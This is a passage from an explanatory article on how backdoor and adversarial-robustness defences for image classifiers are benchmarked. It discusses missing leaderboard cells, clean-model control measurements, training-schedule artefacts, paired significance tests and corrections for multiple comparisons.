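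Judging by the public leaderboard, many of these seem to be on Tiny ImageNet. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) compared the accuracy of the leaderboard's victim models at the four poisoning ratios up to 5%. With four networks, each dataset should allow 16 comparisons. All 16 were possible on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but only 15 on CIFAR-100 and 10 on Tiny ImageNet.

Gaps of this kind bias a row mean upwards, because the missing cells are likely to be ones where the defence would have done badly. Take two invented defences, X and Y, with these ratings:

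| | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | Mean of available cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Y | 0.85 | missing | 0.85 |

Y has the higher mean, although X did better on the only dataset they share. Comparing the two only on shared cells puts X first, but discards X's result on Tiny ImageNet. The gap in Y's results could instead be filled. If Y ran out of time or memory, its user would still have the original victim, which has a DER of 0.5, so Y's mean would be 0.675, below X's. If nobody tried to run Y, its missing DER could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and its mean anywhere from 0.425 to 0.925. A benchmark should therefore record why each cell is empty.

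### How much clean data does the defender have?

*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) uses the BackdoorBench software to test 16 ways of repairing a classifier that has already been trained with a backdoor. It combines eight attacks, three datasets, four networks and three poisoning ratios into 288 attack scenarios. In each scenario, the defender received 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class, with a different random sample for each of ten repeats. The paper reports 122,236 experiments in total.

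The full grid would have 288 × 16 × 3 × 10 = 138,240 experiments, 16,004 more than were run. Three reductions would roughly account for the gap. Neural Cleanse searches for a possible trigger for every class, which takes too long when there are many classes, so the team ran it only on CIFAR-10, which removes 5,760 experiments. Their I-BAU program did not work with the MobileNet network, which removes another 2,160. CLP uses no clean images, so changing the sample would have no effect, and running it once per scenario would remove 8,352. These reductions total 16,272, which is 268 more than the gap.

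The missing cells should have helped Neural Cleanse, because it was tested only on the dataset with the fewest classes. It was still much worse than fine-pruning, a method from 2018, at removing backdoors and restoring the true labels, which makes its poor result more convincing.

The amount of clean data mattered most for defences that fine-tune the model. With fewer images, FT-SAM, PBE and NAD lost much more clean accuracy, probably because they overfitted the small sample. Defences that remove neurons were generally less affected. A ranking made with 100 images per class may therefore not hold for someone who has only two images per class.

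Defences also did worse on harder datasets. Most of the leading defences restored the true label of fewer triggered images on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10, and fewer still on Tiny ImageNet. The effect may be larger than it appears, because 100 images per class means 1,000 images on CIFAR-10 but 20,000 on Tiny ImageNet. Changing the network had less consistent effects. ANP left more backdoors working on MobileNet, while CLP reduced clean accuracy more on EfficientNet.

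Dunnett and colleagues found that the poisoning ratio had little effect on most defences, which seems to contradict BackdoorBench. Their charts pool many attacks, networks and datasets, so opposite effects could have cancelled out.

None of the newer methods that remove neurons had better median results than fine-pruning. Among the newer methods that fine-tune, only FT-SAM and SAU removed backdoors and restored labels better than plain fine-tuning, though they lowered clean accuracy somewhat more. The papers that introduced these methods reported larger improvements, usually from a narrower set of tests.

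### From MNIST to ImageNet

*SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge") by Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviews 183 papers on backdoor defences and shows how narrow their tests usually are. About 73% of the defences had results on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% had results on ImageNet. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence.

The team then ran 15 defences against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with four networks and poisoning ratios from 0% to 20%. They kept each defence's default settings. Of more than 3,000 experiments, 2,798 succeeded, taking more than 170 days of computing time.

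The best defence depended on the dataset. PDB, which plants the defender's own backdoor during training, did best on MNIST, with about 99% clean accuracy and an attack success rate below 10%. NAD, which uses a fine-tuned copy of the attacked network as a teacher, did best on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, NAD destroyed the network's accuracy, and only Metasift, which screens the data before training, worked. Metasift kept clean accuracy between about 66% and 80% and the attack success rate at about 1% or less. On CIFAR-100, however, it left networks with only about 12% clean accuracy.

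Some of these reversals may come from poor tuning, because the comparison used default settings throughout. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimated several defences. But a defender usually cannot tune a defence to lower the attack success rate, because measuring that rate requires knowing the trigger.

Results also depended on the network. With the defence Trap and Replace on CIFAR-100, the attack success rate was about 7% for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, but about 51% for ViT-B/16, a transformer.

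Missing cells also affect this study's summary scores. To measure how consistent a defence is, Abad and colleagues calculated how far its attack success rate on each dataset lies from its average over datasets:

$$\text{MADS}_d = \frac{1}{E\,|D|} \sum_{e=1}^{E} \sum_{i=1}^{|D|} \big| \text{ASR}_{d,e,i} - \mu_{d,e} \big|$$

Here d is the defence, E the number of experimental settings, D the set of datasets and μ the average over datasets in one setting. Lower scores mean more consistent results. Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB had the three best scores. On ImageNet, the first two left networks with almost no clean accuracy. PDB did not work at all on ImageNet, so its good score does not cover that dataset.

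A missing attack can distort an average in the same way. On CIFAR-100, when the poisoning ratio rises from 1% to 5%, the average attack success rate falls from 33.2% to 20.5% against NAD and from 36.7% to 22.0% against PDB. Much of this fall may be due to the absence of Narcissus from the 5% average, rather than the higher poisoning ratio. Narcissus, one of the five attacks, was among the hardest to remove. It poisons images of a single class without changing their labels, and a whole CIFAR-100 class is only 1% of the training set, so it cannot be run at 5%.

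Abad and colleagues also ran the defences on networks with no backdoor, and some defences still lowered accuracy substantially. Clean accuracy on the CIFAR-100 networks averaged 68.3% after NAD and 39.6% after I-BAU, compared with 82.4% after BadExpert, which preserves accuracy but removes few backdoors.

### Testing a defence on a network that was never poisoned

Xu and colleagues measured how I-BAU affects the accuracy of a clean network. If it lowers that accuracy, some of the drop it causes in a poisoned network may be unrelated to the backdoor. Xu and colleagues also found that a training setting had distorted BackdoorBench's accuracy figures for three attacks.

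The setting controls the learning rate, the size of the adjustments made to a network during training. Lowering the rate towards the end usually improves accuracy. Most BackdoorBench victims train for 100 epochs (passes through the data) with a rate that falls gradually. For WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware, the rate never falls, because the configuration files schedule the first reduction for epoch 100, when training is already over. BackdoorBench kept the schedule that the attacks' inventors had used for runs of 600 to 1,000 epochs, but shortened the runs.

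Models backdoored by these three attacks have unusually low clean accuracy. They were the three least accurate backdoored models in 30 of 31 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at poisoning ratios up to 5%. Fine-tuning then gives them some of the training they missed. On CIFAR-10 with 10% poison, fine-tuning and NAD brought their clean accuracy to between 90.0% and 93.5%. The defence therefore appears to improve the network, and its published loss of clean accuracy is negative.

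To separate the cost of the defence from the effect of the backdoor, Xu and colleagues add a control:

1. Train a twin of the victim with the same recipe, schedule and random seed, but without the poison.
2. Check that the trigger does not work on the twin.
3. Apply the same defence to the victim and the twin.
4. Subtract the twin's clean accuracy after the defence from its accuracy before.

They call the result the tare, after the container weight subtracted when weighing something. BackdoorBench's software does not accept a poisoning ratio of zero, so most twins had up to ten poisoned images among 50,000. The team used a twin only if the trigger worked on less than 5% of images. Repeating the test with twins that had no poisoned images changed the tare by at most 0.35 points.

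To confirm that the schedule was the cause, they swapped the schedules of WaNet and BadNets and changed nothing else. The table gives the average tare of fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD, with 11 training runs per row.

| Attack | Learning rate | Twin's accuracy before defence (%) | Tare (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | never falls (original) | 91.50 | −1.84 |
| WaNet | falls | 94.18 | +0.78 |
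| BadNets | falls (original) | 93.71 | +0.50 |
| BadNets | never falls | 91.09 | −2.08 |

The sign depends on the schedule, not the attack, and this pattern held in 131 of 132 individual results. The twins have no working backdoor, so removing one cannot explain the apparent improvement.

The learning rate schedule also affects the other number in the cell. The three defences removed the BadNets backdoor in all 33 tests when the learning rate fell as usual, but in only 15 when it never fell. The WaNet attack worked in 8 of 11 runs with the original schedule and in all 11 with the corrected one.

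### What the defences cost

The next table gives the losses in clean accuracy for BadNets on CIFAR-10, in percentage points. The reported loss is the victim's, which is the only one a leaderboard normally shows.

| Defence | Reported cost | Tare |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 |
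| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |

All seven defences lowered the twin's accuracy, by between 0.13 and 5.70 points, although the drop from fine-tuning is small enough that it could be zero on a completely clean twin. Neural Cleanse lowers the twin's accuracy only if its detector wrongly reports a backdoor. SAU and I-BAU reduced the twin's accuracy more than the victim's. An eighth defence, ABL, lowered the twin's accuracy by 33.2 points, probably because there were no poisoned images to find and it made the network unlearn clean ones.

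Averaged over the seven defences, the victim loses 2.34 points of accuracy (the reported loss) and the twin loses 1.98 (the tare). The difference of 0.36 points does not measure the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor, because the twin starts 2.06 points more accurate than the victim. After the defence, the twin is 2.42 points more accurate, and nobody knows how much of that gap comes from removing the backdoor. Xu and colleagues therefore publish the tare beside the reported loss instead of subtracting it.

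A defence's effect on a clean model's accuracy also depends on how much clean data the defender has. On the team's own networks, fine-pruning lowered a clean model's accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it. Accuracy losses from two papers are therefore not comparable unless both give the amount of data.

### Which rankings change?

Every defence in an attack's column starts from the same victim model, so if that model's accuracy is two points too low, every defence's measured accuracy loss is also two points too low and their order stays the same. In principle, a difference between defences could still be missing from DER, because it counts any gain in accuracy as zero loss. For example, two defences that remove a backdoor equally well and raise accuracy from 90% to 91% and 92% get the same rating. Their ratings would differ if they were measured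 against a properly trained network with 93% accuracy.

Correcting this hardly changes how the defences rank. When Xu and colleagues recalculated DER from the accuracy of a properly trained clean network, none of the 28 pairs among eight defences changed order. With five more defences, one of the 78 pairs did. Retraining the WaNet victim models with the corrected schedule changed the order of three of the 28 pairs, but those differences were too small to be reliable.

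Comparisons between attacks change much more. The schedule used to train the victims accounts for most of the reason fine-tuning seems to improve a network attacked with WaNet and harm one attacked with BadNets. It also distorts averages over attacks. The published average accuracy of the defence TSBD is 91.70%, above the 91.34% of the undefended victims, but without the two victims trained on the faulty schedule, TSBD's average is below that of the undefended victims. On a clean WaNet twin, TSBD raised accuracy by 1.11 points with the original schedule and lowered it by 2.59 with the corrected one. Of the 48 defence papers that Xu and colleagues read in full, two relied mainly on these victims to claim that their defence does not reduce accuracy, and none mentioned that the victims were undertrained.

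The tare can also change which defence is cheaper for someone who doesn't know whether a downloaded network has a backdoor. If the probability of a backdoor is p, the expected cost is

$$(1 - p) \times \text{tare} + p \times \text{reported cost}$$

If a network certainly has a BadNets backdoor, fine-pruning gains 0.22 points and NAD loses 2.10. If only one network in ten has a backdoor, fine-pruning loses 0.92 points on average and NAD loses 0.51. NAD does better when the probability of a backdoor is below about 24%. Xu and colleagues found four pairs of defences whose order changes with this probability for BadNets, but none of the reversals held for WaNet or Blended.

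## Is the difference between two cells larger than the noise?

Many of the ranking changes described so far depend on gaps of one percentage point or less. Under ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, for example, the defences that Scionis and colleagues label C4 and C19 classify 67.9% and 67.8% of images correctly. The team used 1,000 images, so C4 leads by one image. Whether it would still lead in a second test depends partly on what that test changes.

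### Four sources of variation

Two testers who fill the same cell can get different numbers for four reasons:

- They draw different test images, and one set happens to be easier.
- The attack starts from random points, so it finds a harmful change in one run and misses it in another.
- The defence has random parts, such as noise added to the picture, and labels the same image differently each time.
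- They train the defence themselves with different random seeds. The seed sets the network's starting parameters and the order of the training images, so one recipe gives a different network each time.

Which of these matter depends on the claim.

| Source of variation | "This network did better on these images" | "This network does better on images of this kind" | "This training method is better" |
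|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | no | yes | yes |
| Attack's random starts | yes | yes | yes |
| Randomness in the defence | yes | yes | yes |
| Training seed | no | no | yes |

Someone choosing between two released networks will use those exact networks, so it doesn't matter how a retrained copy would perform. Showing that one training method is better than another requires training several networks with each method. RobustBench ranks released networks, but people often read it as a ranking of methods.

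Ten runs of PGD on the same 1,000 images may agree closely and still be a poor guide to results on the next 1,000, because repeated runs don't measure the noise from the choice of images. For language models, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from variation in the model's answers. Testing a model repeatedly on the same questions reveals only prediction noise.

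Random starts usually seem to matter little when the attack is strong. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021), which proposes altering each picture slightly before classifying it, repeats its main evaluations three times. For one adversarially trained network with no random parts, the reported variation was at most 0.05% under each of eight attacks. With random noise added to the input, the variation was 0.14% under Square Attack and 0.03% under AutoAttack.

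Noisy gradients can make an attack on a randomised defence too weak on every run, so repeating the runs doesn't solve the problem. Attackers reduce the noise by averaging gradients over many random draws. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) averages over 20 draws and reports a robust accuracy of 76.63% ± 0.76% for a randomised CIFAR-10 defence, 5.34 points above the best earlier randomised defence it cites. That lead is about seven times the stated margin, so chance is a less serious concern than whether 20 draws were enough.

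### The standard error of a difference

If a defence classifies a share p of N randomly drawn images correctly, the standard error of that share is

$$\text{SE}(p) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

The standard error is roughly how much the measured accuracy tends to differ from the accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images. For C19 it is √(0.678 × 0.322 / 1000), or 1.5 points. A range of about two standard errors either side of the measured accuracy, here 64.9% to 70.7%, would include the true accuracy in about 95% of such tests.

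When two defences are tested on separate sets of N images, the errors combine:

$$\text{SE}(p_1 - p_2) = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{N} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{N}}$$

For C4 and C19 this gives 2.1 points, about 20 times the gap between them. A lead would have to be about 4.1 points to be distinguishable from noise.

### Why the same images call for a paired test

But C4 and C19 were tested on the same 1,000 images. An unusually easy set would raise both scores, and most of that increase cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The unpaired formula ignores this, so it usually overstates the uncertainty in the difference.

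A paired analysis needs to know which images each defence got right. The two accuracies alone don't settle this, so suppose the results were as follows:

| | C19 correct | C19 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| C4 correct | 638 | 41 |
| C4 wrong | 40 | 281 |

The defences agree on 919 images, which contribute nothing to the gap. Only the other 81 matter. Let b be the number that only C4 gets right and c the number that only C19 gets right. Score each image +1, −1 or 0 accordingly. The gap is the average of these scores, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √N:

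$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}\,}$$

With b = 41 and c = 40, the paired formula gives 0.9 points, less than half the unpaired figure of 2.1. If the two defences made unrelated mistakes, they would disagree on about 436 images, and both formulas would give 2.1 points.

McNemar's test uses the same two counts. If neither defence is better, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either of them, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

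$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

A value above 3.84 occurs by chance about 5% of the time. Here it is 1/81, or 0.01, so there is no evidence that C4 is better. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes the test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, and a later correction that replaces (b − c)² with (|b − c| − 1)² because counts are whole numbers. With 81 disagreements, a split of 50 to 31 gives a corrected value of 4.0, so C4 would need to lead by 19 images, or 1.9 points, to exceed 3.84.

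Pairing helps more when the two sets of results move together more closely. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) measures how much it helps when comparing accuracy on the same pictures before and after a change. Pairing reduced the standard error by about 40% for digital corruptions, but by less than 10% for the most extreme recaptured images. A 40% reduction would give the difference between C4 and C19 a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the 0.9 above may be too low. But two defences under attack are a different kind of pair, so the reduction could be larger or smaller.

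*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired comparisons of language models where practical, and corrects the standard error for questions that come in related groups. The same correction would also work for a test set with several photographs of one object. Ten pictures of the same truck provide less information than pictures of ten different trucks, so treating them as independent makes the standard error too small.

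### How many images does a one-point gap need?

If q is the share of images on which two defences disagree and g is the gap, the number of images needed for the gap to reach the 5% threshold is roughly

$$N \approx q \left(\frac{1.96}{g}\right)^2$$

For a gap of one point, g is 0.01.

| Images on which the defences disagree | Standard error with 1,000 images (points) | Images needed for a one-point gap |
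|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.45 | 770 |
| 8% | 0.89 | 3,070 |
| 15% | 1.22 | 5,760 |
| 44% (unrelated mistakes) | 2.09 | 16,800 |

Even with that many images, a test would detect a true one-point gap only about half the time, because the measured gap is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. Detecting it four times out of five takes about twice as many images. At 8% disagreement that is around 6,300, which is fewer than the 10,000 in the CIFAR-10 test set. An unpaired comparison would need more than three times as many images as the test set contains.

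The formula also gives a quick check for published results. A lead is significant if, counted in images, it is at least about twice the square root of the number of disagreements. The FTA2C network described earlier trailed ordinary adversarial training by eight images in 10,000 under AutoAttack. That gap would be significant only if the two networks disagreed on 16 images or fewer, which is very unlikely for networks trained separately. The top network on RobustBench leads its MeanSparse version by 61 images, which is significant with up to 968 disagreements. MeanSparse only adds a component to the same network, so the two versions probably disagree on fewer images than that, which would make the lead significant.

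Many of the gaps between defences in Scionis and colleagues' results are too small to meet the threshold. Seventeen of their CIFAR-10 defences keep some accuracy at 8/255 in ℓ∞, so the ranking has 16 gaps between neighbours. If each neighbouring pair disagreed on 8% of images, eight of the 16 gaps would be below the threshold, even without correcting for testing many pairs. With the unpaired standard error, 12 would be below it.

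The choice of attack can also reverse such small gaps. C1 leads C18 by one image under AutoAttack but trails it by three under the team's 12,000-query set.

### Sixteen runs of one attack

DEEPSEC published its results without error bars. In the 16 FGSM reruns mentioned earlier, Carlini found a mean success rate of 32.7% and a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The results were roughly normally distributed, so about a third of runs would fall outside the range from 26% to 40%.

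The difference between two independent cells with that much variation has a standard deviation of 6.8 × √2, or 9.6 points. Two cells would therefore have to differ by nearly 19 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. In the same set of MNIST results, DEEPSEC gives success rates of 75.6% for the basic iterative method and 82.4% for PGD. If those attacks vary as much as FGSM does, the 6.8-point gap between them could easily be due to chance. Carlini concludes that many of the pairwise comparisons in that table would not be statistically significant.

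The critique doesn't say what changed from run to run. Standard FGSM has no random start, so the same network and images should produce the same result every time. Fresh draws of 1,000 images would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points, and a standard deviation of 6.8 points would require draws of about 48 images. Retraining the undefended network each time seems a likelier explanation, though a bug in the code could also explain the variation.

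The run-to-run variation in the FGSM figure matters much less when comparing two defences under FGSM than when comparing FGSM with another attack, because DEEPSEC tests every defence on the same saved images. Averaging 16 runs would cut the standard error of the FGSM figure to 1.7 points.

### How much does the training seed matter?

Several papers on adversarial training report repeated runs in their appendices. Three are from 2025, namely *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* and *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*. The older ones are *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023), *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) and *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*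 (2021).

| Paper | Test | Runs per method | Standard deviation of robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* | PGD, CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes | 5 | 0.15 |
| *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* | A version of AutoAttack that changes few pixels | 3 | 0.2 to 0.7 |
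| *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* | PGD with 100 steps, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.13 to 0.18 |
| *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* | CIFAR-10 | 3 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ and their union, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.3 to 0.8 |

A standard deviation estimated from three runs is very uncertain, so the differences between rows may not mean much. Most of the values are well below one point, but so are many leaderboard gaps. Among the 16 RobustBench networks between 56% and 62% on CIFAR-10, described earlier, the average gap between neighbouring networks is at most 0.4 points. With one network per method, a gap has to exceed about 0.6 points to stand out from the noise if the seed standard deviation is 0.2 points, and 1.4 points if it is 0.5. In the second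 case, resolving a gap of 0.4 points would take about a dozen networks per method.

This objection doesn't apply to larger gains. In the 2023 paper, adding self-distillation raised mean robust accuracy from 52.6% to 54.91% over five runs of each method, and the standard error of that difference is only about 0.1 points. A result from *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* is less certain. At 4/255, its new method scores 62.12% ± 0.42 and training against plain FGSM scores 61.58% ± 0.12. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the gap is about two standard errors, but with three runs of each method it would need to be nearly four to count as larger than the noise. At 10/255, the new method leads its closest rival by 3.4 points, which is large enough.

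Part of the seed-to-seed variation may come from the choice of test images. If two equally robust networks disagree at random on 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set, their scores will typically differ by about 0.26 points, which is the difference that a seed standard deviation of 0.18 produces. So the five ordinary networks in the 2023 paper might be equally robust on images in general, and their scores might differ only because of the particular 10,000 images in the test set.

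A seed can also make a network weaker on nearly every image. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) trained ordinary and robust MNIST networks with five seeds each and measured the lengths of harmful changes. The lengths varied less between seeds for one image than between images for one seed. This is only mildly reassuring, because a larger test set reduces the noise from differences between images but not a seed's overall effect.

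### A much larger seed effect

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) reports far more variation in certified robustness. This is the share of images for which a program can prove that no change within the budget alters the network's answer. Le and Cao trained ten small networks on MNIST, changing only the seed, and gave the program five minutes per image. The networks' clean accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 points, but their certified robustness at ε = 0.007 averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On a second dataset, photographs of frost on Mars, the largest standard deviation in certified robustness was 11.8 points.

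Le and Cao compare these figures with the largest gains in 11 papers on certified robustness, which ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points. None of the 11 papers reported confidence intervals. The comparison is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the gains were due to chance, because the ten networks had ordinary training, while the 11 papers propose ways of making networks more robust or easier to certify. A gain smaller than the standard deviation can also be real if it is averaged over enough runs.

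Le and Cao tested each network on only 100 images. For most budgets on the Mars data, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, not much more than such a small sample could produce by itself. The MNIST effect is harder to attribute to the small sample. When they split the 100 MNIST images in half, the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.97. On the Mars data, the correlation fell as low as 0.31.

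They also warn against training several networks and keeping the one with the best test result. With a seed standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of five networks will score about 0.6 points above the method's average, which is more than the typical gap between neighbours in the crowded part of the RobustBench list. Some or all of that advantage may disappear on new images. Le and Cao cite an earlier study of clean accuracy in which the seeds that did better on one test set did no better, on average, on a second.

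## What goes wrong when hundreds of pairs are compared at once?

A test at the usual 5% level gives a significant result for two equally robust defences about one time in twenty. In a benchmark the size of DEEPSEC, with 13 defences and 16 attacks, the defences form 13 × 12 / 2 = 78 pairs, and testing every pair under every attack takes 78 × 16 = 1,248 tests. If all the defences were equally robust, about 62 of these tests would still give a significant result.

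The figure of 62 is an average. False positives tend to cluster because each defence appears in 12 pairs and every column uses the same images. A defence that happens to do well on the chosen images can appear to beat several rivals consistently under most of the attacks.

Researchers have often ignored the problem. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, reviewed five years of papers from a leading machine-learning conference and found that only a few each year used even the simplest correction.

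### Three corrections

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. A p-value is the probability that two equally good defences would show a gap at least as large as the measured one. With 1,248 tests, the correction accepts a difference only if its p-value is at most 0.05/1,248, or about 0.00004. The chance of at least one false positive, known as the familywise error rate, cannot exceed the sum of the chances for the separate tests, so it is at most 5%, however closely the tests are related.

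Real differences become harder to detect. If two defences disagree on 10% of 1,000 images, the gap between them has a standard error of 1.0 percentage point.

| Number of tests | Bonferroni threshold | Gap needed with 1,000 images (points) | Images needed for a one-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 3,840 |
| 12 | 0.0042 | 2.9 | 8,210 |
| 78 | 0.00064 | 3.4 | 11,660 |
| 1,248 | 0.00004 | 4.1 | 16,870 |

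If two defences disagree on 100 images, those images have to split at least 60 to 40 for the difference to be statistically significant in a single test, and at least 71 to 29 when there are 1,248 tests.

The 12 tests in the second row compare one new defence with 12 older ones, using a single score for each defence. The 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 are enough to detect a one-point gap with 12 tests but not with 78. Demšar advises against testing every pair when the only question is whether a new method beats the existing ones.

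Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and never finds fewer differences. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{\alpha}{m - k + 1}$$

where α is the permitted familywise error rate. The smallest p-value has to pass Bonferroni's threshold, the next has to pass a slightly easier one, and so on. At the first failure the tester stops and accepts only the differences that have already passed.

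The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the differences declared real. The tester again sorts the p-values, then finds the largest k for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\, q$$

and accepts the first k differences, where q is the permitted rate. Four defences form six pairs, and the next table applies all three methods at 5% to six invented p-values.

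| k | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 6 | 0.300 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Five of the differences are significant without correction. Bonferroni's method keeps one, Holm's keeps three and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps four.

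In a large matrix, Holm's method gains little over Bonferroni's. If 600 of the 1,248 differences have already passed, the gap needed for the next one falls only from 4.1 points to 4.0. Benjamini–Hochberg lowers the required gap to about 2.3 points, but up to 5% of the accepted differences, or about 30 of 600, may be false on average. This guarantee also assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a particular way, and comparisons that share a defence may not meet that condition. A stricter version works for any relation between the tests, but with 1,248 tests it divides every p-value threshold by about 7.7.

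The choice between controlling the familywise error rate and the false discovery rate should depend on how the results will be used. A published claim that one defence beats another should remain significant under Holm's method, which controls the familywise rate. A researcher looking through a matrix for pairs worth studying can tolerate some false leads, so controlling the false discovery rate is enough. Demšar considers the false discovery rate less suitable for comparing learning algorithms because the researcher has to decide what rate is acceptable, but the researcher also has to choose a familywise rate, such as 5%.

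The choice between Bonferroni's method and Benjamini–Hochberg can change which results count as significant. When Xu and colleagues tested whether seven backdoor defences lower a clean network's accuracy, the drop was significant for five defences under Bonferroni and for all seven under Benjamini–Hochberg. *Auto-ART* used Bonferroni's method for 21 tests of its robustness-testing software, and all the improvements it reports met the threshold of 0.0024.

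### Testing mean ranks

The tests so far treat images as the sample. Demšar recommends treating datasets as the sample when comparing several classifiers on several datasets. To apply this approach to an attack-defence matrix, the tester substitutes attacks for datasets.

The Friedman test ranks the k defences within each of the N columns, from 1 for the best to k for the worst, and averages each defence's ranks to get R. It then calculates

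$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)} \left[ \sum_{j=1}^{k} R_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4} \right]$$

If the defences are equally good, their average ranks should be close together and the statistic small. A large value indicates that at least some of the defences differ, and the Nemenyi test then looks for which. Two defences differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than the critical difference,

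$$CD = q_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

where q depends on the number of defences and already allows for testing every pair. For 10 defences, q is 3.164 at the 5% level. With 16 attacks, the critical difference is 3.164 × √(110/96), or about 3.4 ranks, on a scale that only runs from 1 to 10. Reducing it to one rank would take 184 attacks.

In the invented matrix of three defences and four attacks, the average ranks are 1.5 for D1, 2.5 for D2 and 2.0 for D3. The Friedman statistic is 2.0, well below the 6.5 needed for significance in a table this small. But D1 and D3 differ by 500 images out of 1,000 under A4, which noise could not plausibly explain. The Friedman test does not detect this difference because its sample size is only four attacks, and because it uses only D1's third-place rank under A4, not how far D1 fell behind.

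The test also assumes that the columns are independent, but attacks often are not. Six of the 15 attacks that Dong and colleagues used came from three methods (FGSM, the basic iterative method and a momentum version of it), each run once with access to the defence and once as a transfer attack. *Survival Analysis with Adversarial Regularization* (2023), which tests medical prediction models, counts every combination of dataset, attack method and attack strength as a separate column, so the same attack at several strengths counts several times.

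Suppose, as an extreme case, that 16 columns are really four attacks with four exact copies of each. The average ranks are the same as for four attacks, but the formula uses N = 16 instead of 4, so the statistic is four times too large. If ten defences were equally good, the test would report a difference about nine times in ten instead of one time in twenty. The critical difference would come out as 3.4 ranks, when it should be 6.8.

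Real attacks are less alike than copies, so the error is usually smaller, but its size is hard to know. A tester can repeat the analysis with one attack from each family and check whether the result still holds. Even if the attacks were independent, average ranks would be a poor measure of security, for the same reason that average accuracies are.

### When a third defence changes the result for two others

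The Nemenyi test's result for two algorithms can also depend on which other algorithms are included in the comparison. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) demonstrates this with invented results on 20 datasets. Algorithm A scores 50 on the first ten datasets and 80 on the rest, while B scores 80 and then 50. They are equally good overall, and a test of A against B alone shows no difference. Adding three other algorithms moves the average ranks of A and B 1.5 places apart, because the added algorithms mostly fall between A and B on the first ten datasets and outside them on the last ten. That gap exceeds the critical difference of 1.4, so A and B count as significantly different.

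Including other algorithms in the comparison can also hide a real difference between two of them. In a second example, B is better than A by 1.5 standard deviations, and three other algorithms are much better than both. A test of A and B alone detects the difference 94% of the time, but the mean-rank test detects it only 4.6% of the time. The three strong algorithms don't change the distance between A and B in the ranking, but with five competitors instead of two, the distance needed for significance is √5 times as large.

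With real classifiers, too, whether the difference between two of them is significant can depend on which others are in the comparison. Benavoli and colleagues compared two versions of naive Bayes on 54 datasets, each time adding two of five other classifiers. The difference between the two versions was significant with seven of the ten possible pairs of added classifiers and not with the other three.

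Papers that introduce a defence often rank weaker versions of it as well, to show what each component contributes. A rival that beats the new defence may be only one rank ahead. But if the new defence wins, all its weaker versions can rank between the two, which makes the rival look much worse.

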